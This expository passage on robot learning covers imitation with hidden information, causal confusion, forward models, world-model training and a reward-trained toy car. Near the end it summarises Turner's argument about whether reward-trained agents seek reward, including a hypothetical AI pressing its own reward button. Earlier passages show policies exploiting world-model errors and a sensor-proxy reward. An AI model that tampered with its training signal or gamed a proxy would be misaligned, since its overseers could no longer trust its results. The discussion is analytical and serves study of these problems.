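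Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden fact. Training makes the learner more likely to choose the expert's action. The learner's own action is kept in its memory, but the learner is not trained to copy it. In Laskey and colleagues' simulation, a more capable learner made DAgger unnecessary, but when the expert has information hidden from the learner, neither a larger network nor more recordings will remove the error.

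Existing recordings cannot replace the expert here. If the operator in a recording begins with the left hand but the learner chooses its right, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with the right hand does not help, because the block was on the right there. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the hidden fact might be.

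### The right cue in view, and the wrong one learned

Policies can also fail when the robot can see everything it needs. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can copy the recorded driver well by braking when the light is on. When it drives alone, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. An identical network that learns with the dashboard covered has to respond to a pedestrian in the road, and drives well.

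De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

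A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues also report, shows the same pattern. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's recent path had a prediction error of 0.83 on unseen recordings, compared with 0.99 for a policy that did not. Yet the first policy covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions, so a designer who compared the two only on recordings would have chosen the one that drove worse.

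This problem, called causal confusion in the article's title, can arise without anything as conspicuous as a warning light. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which will work until someone moves the bowl. Pomerleau's van made the same kind of mistake when it steered by a ditch.

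The Maniformer team cites causal confusion and hidden information together, but the two problems call for opposite remedies, because the robot that cannot see the block needs more information and the network that relies on the brake light would do better with less.

De Haan and colleagues try to find out which inputs matter. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs by randomly switching some off and telling the network which ones remain. A set of n inputs has 2^n subsets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. They then either run the resulting policies and compare their scores, or ask an expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. The second method needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger, but both work only if the misleading cue can be switched off separately from the useful ones.

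*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises these tests for using simplified environments with the misleading cue added by hand. It focuses on the most common misleading cue, the previous action, and proposes a method that needs only recordings. Swamy and colleagues prove that the learner must interact with the environment to avoid compounding errors, so they doubt that any method using only recordings can offer strong guarantees.

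People can also indicate which cues they used. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking to guide the network's training. Combining it with OREO, an earlier method that randomly blanks out whole objects in the pictures, works better than OREO alone. Gaze helps to pick out the relevant object in the picture, but an operator looking at the hidden block would be looking at something outside the picture.

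### Hidden facts that show up later

Memory is useful when later readings reveal the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues consider tasks in which the fact stays the same throughout a run, the robot can eventually work it out from its history, and early mistakes can be undone. In such tasks, a learner that trains on its own runs can match the expert's average performance over a long run. A robot that needed 50 steps to work out the hidden fact would waste at most 5 per cent of a 1,000-step run. In simulated control tasks, policies trained on their own runs made good use of their history, while policies trained only on recordings did worse with the history than without it.

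The guarantee does not cover a fact that never affects the robot's readings, or one that keeps changing and appears in them only briefly. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns but is recorded on video without sound. It presents an algorithm that determines whether imitation can succeed when the demonstrator and the learner observe different things.

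Legged robots are the best-known success in training with information hidden from the robot. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground without seeing it. *PA-LOCO* (2024) describes two phases in this training. First, a teacher policy learned with privileged information, meaning facts about the terrain that the real robot would not have. Then a student policy learned to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from measurements the robot's sensors could supply.

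The student needs a way to make up for the missing facts. In *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the teacher receives the contact state of the feet, the contact forces and the shape of the terrain, and a network condenses these into a short list of numbers. The student estimates this list from its body's past sensor readings. *Learning Bipedal Walking on a Quadruped Robot via Adversarial Motion Priors* (2024) applies the method to a four-legged robot that walks on two legs, using a list of 24 numbers, 16 of which describe the terrain. The training penalises the student for departing from the teacher's 12 motor commands and for getting the 24 numbers wrong.

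COWBOY, a 2026 system for robots that move around while handling objects, divides the work in a similar way. According to *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), it uses reward to train separate experts for handling objects, then combines their behaviour in a single policy that works from camera images.

The method suits walking because a hidden slope or soft patch affects the legs as soon as a foot lands on it, so the robot gets this information by walking. The hidden block doesn't affect any reading until the camera turns toward it. A simulated teacher can also label any situation the student reaches, without the difficulties that Ross and colleagues' drone pilot had.

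But a teacher that already knows where everything is has no reason to look around, so its student never sees how to search. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Choudhury and colleagues that the behaviour of a student with memory, trained by such a teacher, approaches a rule called QMDP. This rule chooses each action as though all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it gives no value to leaning over to look for a block.

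### Limiting the teacher to the robot's view

The Maniformer team recommend having operators work through the robot's cameras whenever a task involves hidden objects or a choice between different actions. An operator who cannot see the object has to search for it, so the recording includes the search. In the team's tests, people viewing the cameras through a headset felt discomfort after about 19 minutes on average, compared with 62 minutes at an ordinary screen, so the team suggest screens for long sessions.

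The 53 per cent result shows that this restriction is not enough when the operator has learned the block's position some other way. The operator must either not know the position or be told to look first. The policy also needs to keep the earlier images if the block leaves the picture again before the robot chooses a hand.

Leaning over makes a demonstration longer, so a designer who filters out the longest demonstrations could lose the ones in which the robot looks for the block. But some extra movements are worth removing, because the policy learns to copy them. In another experiment, the team replaced up to 80 per cent of the recordings with ones containing pauses and detours, and the trained policy reproduced about 90 per cent of the added path length. The team advise keeping movements that gather information and removing those that only compensate for an awkward control system.

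A designer could limit a simulated teacher in the same way, by withholding facts that the student cannot discover. The teacher would then have to search too, but it would probably take longer to train and perform less well.

### When the camera is on a person's head

Many researchers now record people doing tasks by hand, without a robot. In *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) note that such videos are far more plentiful than robot recordings, but they list differences in body and viewpoint between people and robots among the open challenges. A person can lean into a refrigerator and turn their head in ways a robot cannot, so the recording contains views the robot will never get when it tries the same task.

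Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which demonstrators used grippers like the robot's, with a camera on each wrist and another on the head. Software converted each person's movements into robot movements and calculated how much the positions and angles of the robot's head and grippers would differ from the person's. During training, the network sometimes received no images from the cameras for which this difference was large.

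For each camera and moment, the software ranks the position error and the angle error against all the errors in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the two ranks to get r. The probability of hiding that camera is 0 when r is at most 0.8. Above that, it is:

0.9 × ((r − 0.8) / 0.2)²

At r = 0.9 the probability is 22.5 per cent, and at r = 1 it is 90 per cent. The policy learns to rely less on views the robot cannot reproduce, but it has access to all three cameras when it operates the robot.

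The tasks were moving a computer mouse past a chair to a desk, taking a can of tennis balls out of a deep box and packing it in a bag, and fetching a drink from a refrigerator. Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials per experiment and gave partial credit for completed stages. Masking raised the average score from 77.74 to 91.79 per cent. Most of the gain came from the refrigerator task, where the unmasked policy often failed at the stage with the largest head errors.

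Removing the head camera altogether worked well in the refrigerator task, but the score for moving the mouse was only 20 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for all three cameras without masking. The wrist cameras sometimes could not see the chair, so the robot did not have the information to avoid it. Masking carries a similar risk during training, because if the only view of the relevant object is hidden, the policy can only learn an average of the demonstrated actions. Liu and colleagues limited this risk by hiding only the views with the worst errors. They did not compare their method with hiding cameras at random, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from choosing which views to hide.

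These recordings also leave out how hard the grippers pressed, which the person could feel. They show how the grippers moved, but a hand pushing against a surface may not move at all. On two tasks that depend heavily on contact, folding a cardboard box and hanging up a jacket, policies trained only on human demonstrations scored 6.82 per cent on average. Liu and colleagues then had an operator correct the robot while it worked, and added 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds. The average rose to 50.68 per cent after the first round and 79.77 per cent after the second.

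A robot might not benefit from copying a person's head movements, even if it could do so exactly. Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoAVFlow* that people make rapid eye movements to gather information, and can keep their eyes on an object while their head moves. A camera fixed to the head records the head movement but not the eye movement that compensates for it. Their robot therefore plans its own views. It predicts where the object and its own arm will be, traces straight lines from possible camera positions to points on the object, and favours positions from which nothing blocks the lines and the points fall within the picture. It uses human head movements only as a starting point for this search. The operators who had the robot look for the block avoided the problem because they moved the robot's own camera and could see whether the block was in view.

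## Turning a desired outcome into a correction for the robot's action

Pomerleau's driver and the operators who moved the hidden block supplied actions for the robot to copy. Sometimes a designer can specify only a result. A designer who wants an arm to put its hand on a cup, for example, can give the cup's position but usually not the angle each joint should turn to. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, showed how a network can still learn from examples when an unknown system, such as the arm, lies between its actions and the desired outcomes. In a 1992 article they called this learning with a distal teacher, meaning a teacher that specifies where the hand should end up but not the joint commands that take it there.

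In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, Jordan and Jacobs use "distal" for the coordinates in which people naturally specify a task, such as the position of an arm's endpoint, and "proximal" for the controller's own coordinates, such as joint angles or torques. A camera can measure the endpoint's position in centimetres, so a distal error is a number that training can use. Nolfi uses "distal" differently, for an onlooker's description of a stretch of behaviour in words.

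### Two correct answers with a wrong average

An inverse model is a network that takes a desired outcome and outputs an action. Hoffmann (2005), in *Feed-forward networks as internal models*, describes the direct way to train one. The robot makes random movements and records each joint command with the hand position it produces. The network then trains on these records, with the hand position as input and the joint command as the correct output.

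This can fail even on a very simple arm. Suppose an arm moves in a flat plane and has two links of length 1. If θ₁ is the shoulder's angle from the horizontal and θ₂ is the bend at the elbow, the hand is at:

x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The angles (0°, 90°) put the hand at (1, 1), and so do (90°, −90°), with the elbow bent the other way. If both postures are equally common in the records, a network trained on squared error outputs their average, (45°, 0°). This straightens the arm and puts the hand at (1.41, 1.41), more than half a link's length from the target. The policy that reached for the bare table between two block positions made the same kind of error, but its input was missing a fact about the block. Here the input contains all the necessary information, and either posture would reach the target.

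Vijayakumar's university lecture notes, *Learning with Distal Teachers*, give the condition under which averaging is harmless. The correct actions must form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two correct actions is also correct. If two motors push a cart and their forces must add up to 10, then (2, 8) and (6, 4) are both correct, and so is their average (4, 6).

Random movement also cannot cover every combination of commands for an arm with many joints. The designer can instead use the partly trained network to generate commands for the targets of interest, but Vijayakumar warns that this method can get stuck collecting irrelevant data.

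### Passing the error back through a forward model

Jordan and Rumelhart's remedy is to add a forward model, a network that predicts the outcome of an action. Each posture produces only one hand position, even though two postures can produce the same one, so this network has no conflicting answers to average.

1. The robot tries many actions, and the forward model learns to predict their outcomes.
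2. The designer fixes the forward model's connections.
3. The inverse model receives a target and outputs an action, which the robot carries out.
4. The training procedure compares the outcome with the target and passes the error backward through the forward model. This converts an error in the hand's position into a correction to the joint angles, which the procedure uses to adjust the inverse model.

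Let w be the inverse model's connection strengths, u its action, y the outcome and y* the target. The error to reduce is E = ½‖y* − y‖², and the chain rule of calculus gives:

∂E/∂w = −(∂u/∂w)ᵀ (∂y/∂u)ᵀ (y* − y)

Training moves w a small step in the opposite direction. The first factor, ∂u/∂w, describes how the action changes with the connections, and the designer can calculate it from the network's known structure. The middle factor, ∂y/∂u, describes how the outcome changes with the action. It depends on the arm, and the forward model estimates it. The last factor is the measured miss.

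Suppose the inverse model's first answer for the target (1, 1) is (0°, 60°), which puts the hand at (1.5, 0.87), too far right and slightly low. An accurate forward model predicts that increasing either angle would move the hand left and up, so the formula increases both, the shoulder angle slightly more. Moving to (11°, 69°), for example, cuts the hand's distance to the target from 0.52 to 0.23. Further steps lead to one of the two correct postures rather than to an average of them.

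The posture the network learns depends on where it starts. Vijayakumar shows how a designer can influence this by adding a small penalty on the size of the action, such as the sum of the squared angles. That sum is 8,100 for (0°, 90°) and 16,200 for (90°, −90°), so the penalty favours the first. The method can also stall, for example in the straight posture (45°, 0°). There, a small turn of either joint moves the hand sideways, but the target lies straight inward, so the correction is zero until something bends the elbow slightly.

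### How accurate the forward model has to be

Suppose the forward model treats both links as 1.1 long, so it predicts hand positions 10 per cent too far from the shoulder. Its estimates of ∂y/∂u are also 10 per cent too large, but they point in the right directions. If the robot carries out each action and training uses the real hand's error, the corrections are slightly too big but continue until the real hand reaches (1, 1). A forward model with larger errors can still work if its corrections point in roughly the right direction and the steps are small.

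Vijayakumar notes that training can also use the predicted miss, the distance between the target and the forward model's prediction. The robot then doesn't have to carry out every action, but training stops when the predicted hand position reaches the target at (1, 1). The real hand is at (0.91, 0.91), 0.13 short of the target, and the training doesn't detect this error.

Measuring the real outcome does not help if the forward model gets the direction of an effect wrong. If the model predicts that bending the elbow moves the hand away from the target when bending actually moves it closer, training will teach the robot to straighten its elbow and miss by more.

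### Balancing a pole on a cart

Jordan and Jacobs tested the method on a simulated cart with a hinged pole, where the controller had to choose a force that would keep the pole upright. The only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen too far or the cart had reached the end of its track. This signal did not indicate which way the cart should have moved, so they trained a forward model to predict the inverse of the time until failure from the current state and force. The model's target was 1 at failure, 1/2 one step earlier, 1/3 two steps earlier, and close to 0 when failure was far off. The controller then learned to choose forces that moved this prediction toward 0.

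In 18 of 20 runs the controller learned to balance the pole, and the other two got stuck. Controllers that could balance the pole were rare. When Jordan and Jacobs tested 10,000 combinations of connection strengths from the region where their runs had ended, only 15 worked. But learning was slow. Brody's *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* puts the number of attempts at 5,000 to 30,000.

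Brody traced the slowness to a weakness that Jordan and Jacobs had already noticed. The controller always chooses the same force in the same state, so a forward model can predict failure accurately from the state alone, even if its response to the force is arbitrary. Its predictions are then right for the forces the controller uses, but its estimates for other forces are meaningless, and the correction depends on those estimates. The controller changes its force in a wrong direction, and the forward model adjusts until it is accurate for the new force, but its estimates for other forces may still be wrong. Random disturbances to the force help separate the effect of the force from that of the state, but they also make the time until failure harder to predict.

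Brody's solution was to train a separate network to predict the cart's next state from its current state and the force. This world model describes only the physics, which stay the same when the controller changes. Brody could therefore train it beforehand on combinations of states and forces from the whole range, then freeze it. A second network predicted failure from the next state alone. Eight of 11 controllers learned to balance the pole, most after 100 to 300 failures. The other three never did, but three is too few to show whether this version was less reliable than the original.

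Training the world model took 200 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 400 for the whole system. Brody acknowledged that this would be harder outside a simulator, where someone would have to place the machine in every kind of state or let it move at random until it had reached them all.

### World models for today's robots

Robot world models still predict what an action will lead to, but many now output video. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes action-conditioned world models as predicting how the environment will change, given its current state and the policy's actions. Inverse models are also still in use. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one arrangement in which a video model generates an image of a desired future, and an inverse model finds actions that lead there from the current image. The inverse model is less likely to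 average two postures because the current image shows which way the elbow already bends.

*DiffGR00T* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Jordan and Rumelhart's procedure. It starts with GR00T N1.7, a policy that turns camera images and a typed instruction into coded movement commands. A second network, SONIC, converts these commands into targets for a humanoid robot's 29 body joints, 50 times a second. The policy had learned from recorded commands, and its training did not account for whether the robot would drift or lose its balance while following them.

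Wu and colleagues therefore trained a world model to predict the robot's position, posture and velocity one fiftieth of a second ahead. They froze it and SONIC, predicted ten steps of movement, and compared the result with a reference movement. They then passed the error back through the world model and SONIC to the policy, adjusting about 1 per cent of the policy's parameters. This took about an hour on two graphics cards. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 59.2 to 71.7 per cent, over 240 trials before training and 240 after. The largest gain was in sitting down on a sofa, from 48.3 to 65 per cent. Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a physical robot but reported no success rates for it.

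Training uses the predicted miss, so errors in the world model matter more than they would if the miss were measured. After ten steps, the predicted body position was off by 3 to 4 centimetres and its orientation by 7 to 8 degrees. Wu and colleagues use the model to find which changes would improve the robot's actions, but do not rely on its scores as measurements. To choose how far ahead to predict, they used the model to select the best of four action sequences and compared the result with the simulator's. The model's selection matched the simulator's in 76.8 per cent of cases over five steps, 70.4 per cent over ten and 64.2 per cent over 20, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They chose ten steps, the longest option that passed their 70 per cent threshold.

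Brody's problem with meaningless responses also arises with world models. When Wu and colleagues trained one only on undisturbed runs of SONIC, it explained none of the variation in position that came from choosing different actions in the same state. Adding random noise to the commands raised the explained share to 16 per cent, which is still low. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) argues that tests of world models need to measure action fidelity, which is whether a changed action produces the right change in the predicted result. A model could produce a realistic video while largely ignoring the action, so realism is not a sufficient test.

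### When training exploits the model's errors

A policy can also learn from reward inside a world model, without any error passing back through the model. Suppose one way of grasping a cup succeeds 60 per cent of the time both in reality and in the model, while another succeeds 20 per cent of the time in reality but 90 per cent in the model. Training in the model will favour the second grasp, because it selects for high scores, which can come from good actions or from actions whose results the model overestimates.

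*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows such a case, in which the video model generates a successful grasp but the real robot fails. The policies practise in a video model, while a small network estimates from the generated images whether the task has succeeded. Each new stretch of video builds on earlier generated images, so small errors accumulate. As the policy changes, it also chooses actions unlike those in the video model's training data. On a benchmark of simulated tasks, success in the video model could keep rising while success on the benchmark itself lagged behind.

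Jiang and colleagues then recorded runs of the improved policy in the benchmark and used them to update the video model, which brought the two success rates closer together. They also used two groups of ten tasks to test whether the benefit came simply from more data.

| Runs used to train the video model | Average success of the policy |
|---|---|
| none (the starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
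| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

The extra 1,000 runs added 1.7 percentage points when they came from the starting policy and 6.7 when they came from the improved one. Starting some imagined runs near the point where the policy tended to fail also helped, because errors had fewer steps to build up over. Without these starts, the average was 79.7 per cent. In physical trials, 30 for each of three tasks, the full method raised average success from 51.1 to 80 per cent on a precise arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent on a less precise one. The exploitable errors therefore did not cancel out the benefit of practising in the model.

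Other systems update their models more often. DayDreamer, described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), keeps training its world model on new experience while a physical robot works. *HaWMPO* (2026) relies more on a separate network, which scores how unreliable each imagined run is and reduces the influence of the worst ones on the policy. That network has to learn to recognise the errors, so it could miss some.

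Wu and colleagues kept their world model fixed, as Brody had. Repeated updates would have taken far longer than the one-hour training, and in earlier tests they had made the model less accurate at predicting the effects of actions. But Brody could cover nearly every situation a cart and pole can get into, which is impossible for a humanoid with 29 body joints. Wu and colleagues accept that a fixed model limits how much their policy can improve, and doubt that longer training alone would help.

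## A toy car trained by reward to seek and avoid a light

Jordan and Rumelhart's method needs a measurement of the difference between the result and the target, but Meeden's toy car had less to learn from. After each action, a program outside the car gave it +1, −1 or nothing. The car had to learn from this feedback to keep moving, stay off the walls, and drive toward or away from a light, depending on its goal input.

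### The car, the box and the network

Meeden called the car carbot. It was 23 centimetres long and 15 wide, and it drove in a 1.2 by 0.6 metre box with a light in one corner. Three touch sensors on the front and one on the back detected walls only on contact. Two light sensors on stalks pointed 30 degrees left and right of straight ahead, so carbot sensed the light strongly only when roughly facing it.

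Each action lasted one second. Driving straight moved Carbot about 18 centimetres, while a turn moved it about 11 and changed its heading by 24 degrees. Carbot could not vary its speed, and the box was too narrow for it to drive in a full circle.

The two light readings could add up to at most 2. The goal input stayed at +1 (seek) until the sum rose above 1.7, switched to −1 (avoid) until the sum fell below 0.6, then switched back, and the cycle repeated. The car earned a reward for partial progress if its action raised the sum when seeking or lowered it when avoiding, and was punished otherwise. It was also punished for touching a wall or standing still.

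The network had seven inputs, six from the touch and light sensors and one for the goal. These fed five hidden units, which fed four outputs that controlled the motors. Each hidden unit also received the activity of all five from the previous step, which gave the network a short memory. Training adjusted 89 numbers, including the biases (constants that units add to their inputs).

Five thousand actions on the real car took about an hour and a half, so Meeden trained the networks in a simulator that ran the same number in under a minute. She based the simulator on measurements of the car and added random noise to its position, heading and light readings. When she moved trained networks to the real car, they always did better than in the simulator, probably because the real car's movements were less noisy. All the results below come from the simulator.

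### Turning one number into four corrections

Meeden trained half the networks with complementary reinforcement back-propagation, a method she adapted from Ackley and Littman. It turns a single reward or punishment into a separate error for each output.

1. The network turns its inputs into four numbers between 0 and 1, which form the search vector S.
2. Each number is the probability that the corresponding output bit will be 1. The program draws the four bits at random with these probabilities, and the car carries out the resulting action O.
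3. The program issues a reward, a punishment or neither.
4. After a reward, the error is O − S. After a punishment, it is (1 − O) − S. The training procedure passes this error back through the network and adjusts the connections.

Suppose that a 1 means forward, drive motor on, right and steering motor on, in that order.

| | Forward | Drive motor on | Right | Steering motor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
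| Search vector S | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Action O | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error after reward | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Error after punishment | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Carbot has driven forward and to the left, an action that had a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. A reward makes carbot more likely to repeat the action in similar situations. A punishment pushes each output toward the opposite bit, so the new target is backward and right, with both motors off.

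Punishment pushes carbot toward the opposite of the action it just took. That opposite is only a guess at the right action, so Meeden used a learning rate of 0.1 after punishments and 0.3 after rewards. The guess is often sensible for the direction of travel, since a car that has just hit a wall driving forward should probably back up. But it is always wrong for the drive motor, because carbot must keep moving and every punishment of a moving car pushes the motor toward "off".

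This push is also large in the example. Multiplied by the learning rates, the punishment has a strength of 0.09 toward "off", while a reward would have a strength of only 0.03 toward "on". The networks still overcame the problem quickly by developing a large positive bias on the drive output. It may have helped that standing still was always punished, which pushed the output from "off" toward "on".

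### Scoring a whole trial instead

Meeden trained the other networks with a genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution. This method doesn't change a network's connections while the car is driving. It started with 50 random networks, and each network drove the car for 20 actions from each of six random starting situations. Each action earned points from the following table, and a network's fitness was its total over all 120 actions.

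| Result of the action | Points |
|---|---|
| reached the current light goal | +50 |
| car stood still | −4 |
| car touched a wall | −2 |
| light reading changed the wrong way | −1 |
| light reading changed the right way | +5 |

Only the first applicable line counted, so a car that reached its goal while hitting a wall got the full 50 points. The program then picked two networks at random, copied the fitter one, changed every connection and bias in the copy by a random amount between −1 and 1, and replaced the less fit network with the altered copy. Fifty such replacements made one generation, and a run could last 2,500 generations. Meeden also tried combining parts of two successful networks, but this often worsened performance. Two networks can solve the same task with quite different connections, so parts taken from each may not work together.

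In her thesis, Meeden describes an earlier version of the table in which the order of the two penalties was reversed, with 7 points deducted for touching a wall and 2 for standing still. She wrote that the values represented her bias about the task but the algorithm was not very sensitive to their ratios.

Under the table, a step in the wrong direction scores 6 points less than a step in the right one, while reaching a goal adds 50, so a network that takes detours, ignoring the light for a few steps, can still score well if its route is reliable. Complementary reinforcement back-propagation doesn't allow such detours, because it corrects the network after every wrong step. It also used far fewer actions, with a limit of 750,000 per run compared with 15 million for the genetic algorithm.

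### With a goal, without one, and with delayed reward

Meeden compared the methods under three conditions, with ten runs of each method per condition. In the first, the networks had the goal input, and training used rewards for every change in the light. In the second, the goal input was always 0, although the goals still alternated and determined the rewards. In the third, the networks had the goal input again, but the only light-based reward came when the car reached its current goal. Punishments for touching walls and standing still applied in all three.

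She stopped a run early if the network was punished for no more than 35 per cent of 5,000 actions. She also kept runs that missed this target but came reasonably close, and excluded the others. She then measured the share of punished actions over 300 steps, starting from the centre of the box, and the average number of steps to the goal from 70 random situations. A network that failed to reach the goal within 50 steps scored 51.

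| Condition | Method | Punished actions | Steps to goal | Runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full information | back-propagation | 24.18% | 13.35 | 1 |
| full information | genetic algorithm | 33.29% | 13.61 | 2 |
| no goal input | back-propagation | 49.04% | 26.95 | 0 |
| no goal input | genetic algorithm | 45.52% | 24.71 | 0 |
| delayed light reward | back-propagation | 66.71% | 33.27 | 0 |
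| delayed light reward | genetic algorithm | 36.71% | 14.29 | 2 |

Untrained networks were punished for about 93 per cent of their actions and took about 43 steps, so every combination learned something. With full information, the two methods reached the goals equally fast, but back-propagation produced significantly fewer punished actions. This is partly because the genetic algorithm selected for points, not for a low percentage of punished actions.

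Both methods did much worse without the goal input, and the difference between them was not significant. The genetic algorithm's decline surprised Meeden, because most of its networks used the same manoeuvre for both goals even when they had the input. Perhaps the input had affected the timing of the turns. In her thesis, removing the goal had made almost no difference to the genetic algorithm, but that comparison used three runs per condition and a different test.

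Back-propagation and the genetic algorithm gave clearly different results when reward was delayed. Back-propagation uses each reward to adjust the network only for the action just taken. When carbot reaches the light, the last turn gets credit, but the five or ten actions that brought it there do not. Even after 750,000 actions, fewer than 1 per cent of actions earned a reward, and raising the learning rate for rewards to 1.0 did not help. The genetic algorithm did not need to assign credit to individual actions, because it copied or discarded whole networks.

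The genetic algorithm's average with delayed reward leaves out two of its ten runs, while the back-propagation average includes all ten. This makes the genetic algorithm look somewhat better than it was, but it cannot explain the gap between the two methods. Even if both missing networks had been no better than untrained ones, the genetic algorithm's average would have been about 48 per cent, still well below 67.

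### Avoiding the light without leaving it

The two methods also produced different driving patterns. With full information, five of the nine back-propagation networks drove forward and left in a semicircle to seek the light, then backward and left in another semicircle to avoid it. The other four backed up to one side and then drove forward, also using different actions for each goal.

Only one of the eight networks evolved with the genetic algorithm had a separate manoeuvre for each goal. Four made a two-point turn for both goals, driving forward and right, backward and left, then forward and right again. When seeking the light, they first moved away from it. The other three alternated single backward and forward turns, so the car traced a star as it slowly rotated near the light. Without a goal input, most back-propagation networks had no recognisable strategy, but eight of the ten evolved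 networks still used the star or the two-point turn. The other two traced a star to face the light and then approached it in a partial semicircle, as did four of the eight evolved networks with delayed reward.

After a successful semicircle, carbot was still fairly near the light but facing away, though an onlooker who heard that it had learned to avoid the light would expect to find it in the far corner. The program counted "avoid" as complete when the two light readings added up to less than 0.6, and these readings depended more on the car's heading than on its distance from the light. If carbot had backed straight away from the light, it would have ended up as far from it as the box allowed, but both sensors would still have faced the light and the sum of their readings would have been well above 0.6.

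The threshold left little room for anything else. Because of the background light, a single reading rarely fell below 0.25, so the sum rarely fell below 0.5. Five left turns in reverse change the heading by 120 degrees, which is enough to point the sensors away from the light. The goals also alternated, so a car that had only turned away from the light was in a good position to turn back and seek it again.

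Meeden counted this as a success, which it was by her scoring. "Avoid the light" is a distal description, but the reward depended on a proximal quantity, the sum of two sensor readings. A designer who wanted the car to stay far from the light would have had to reward distance directly, perhaps by measuring the car's position with an overhead camera.

### Replacing the missing goal from memory

Seek always followed avoid, so a network without a goal input could still do better than chance by keeping track of which phase it was in. In three of the ten back-propagation networks of this kind, Meeden found a hidden unit that behaved somewhat like the missing signal. The unit's activity was usually at its maximum of 1 and dropped sharply for a few steps just as the car was completing a seek goal. In the example she shows, it also dropped several times when no goal was near.

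These three networks took an average of 20.21 steps to reach a goal, compared with 29.84 for the other seven, and were punished for 45.85 per cent of their actions, compared with 52.23 per cent. (These figures imply an average of 50.3 per cent for all ten, slightly above the 49.04 in Meeden's summary.) The unit may have caused the improvement, but Meeden did not test this by disabling it. Networks that learned well for other reasons might also have been more likely to develop such a unit.

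Memory can replace the goal input only if the goals follow a pattern. In her thesis, Meeden also trained a simpler simulated robot that moved left or right along a line with a light in the middle. When she put the goals in random order and cleared the networks' memory before each one, the networks without a goal input usually headed for the light every time, even when the goal was to avoid it.

Receiving the goal input all the time caused a different problem for this simpler robot. Most networks ignored the light and learned to go one way for "seek" and the other way for "avoid". Because the starting positions were random, a robot that always went left for "seek" moved away from the light half the time. Networks that received the goal only on the first step of each new task had to use the light afterwards, and they were punished for 38.1 per cent of their actions, compared with 50.7 per cent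 for networks that received it throughout.

Carbot showed the opposite pattern in the thesis. With back-propagation, 41.2 per cent of its actions were punished when the goal input was constant, 62.6 per cent when the input appeared only on the first step, and 56.2 per cent when there was none. Early in training, carbot might need hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so a signal at the start was hard to connect with what followed. In its box, no single direction worked for either goal, so the network could not rely on the goal input alone.

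The signal can also come from another network instead of a designer. In a later experiment, Meeden recorded the hidden units of a successful network each time it reached a goal, along with the five preceding sets of inputs. A new network then received whichever recording matched its current inputs, instead of a goal. It learned faster than networks with the ordinary goal input. The recordings specified no actions, but they indicated when to change from one manoeuvre to another.

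### Whether a learner comes to want its reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that systems trained by reward, even ones much more capable than carbot, are trying to earn it. He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may later discover that the button changes its network. It could then press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason to expect that it would.

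Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Although training favours whatever earns the most reward, he argues that it need not produce such agents, because it favours everything that always accompanies reward just as strongly. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours obtaining reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, but did not produce creatures whose aim is to pass on genes.

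Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that their conditions don't hold in practice, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

He later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that precede it. In the revised version, he argues that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and shapes the network in the process.

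Carbot can illustrate this mechanism. Its training method, complementary reinforcement back-propagation, resembles REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner names. After a reward, both methods push the outputs by O − S. After the punishment in the earlier example, REINFORCE would push the drive output down by only 0.1, while Carbot's method pushes it down by 0.9. Carbot's network had no input for reward. The program calculated the reward outside the network and used it to change the connections. The trained networks still drove their semicircles in the tests, where there was no reward.

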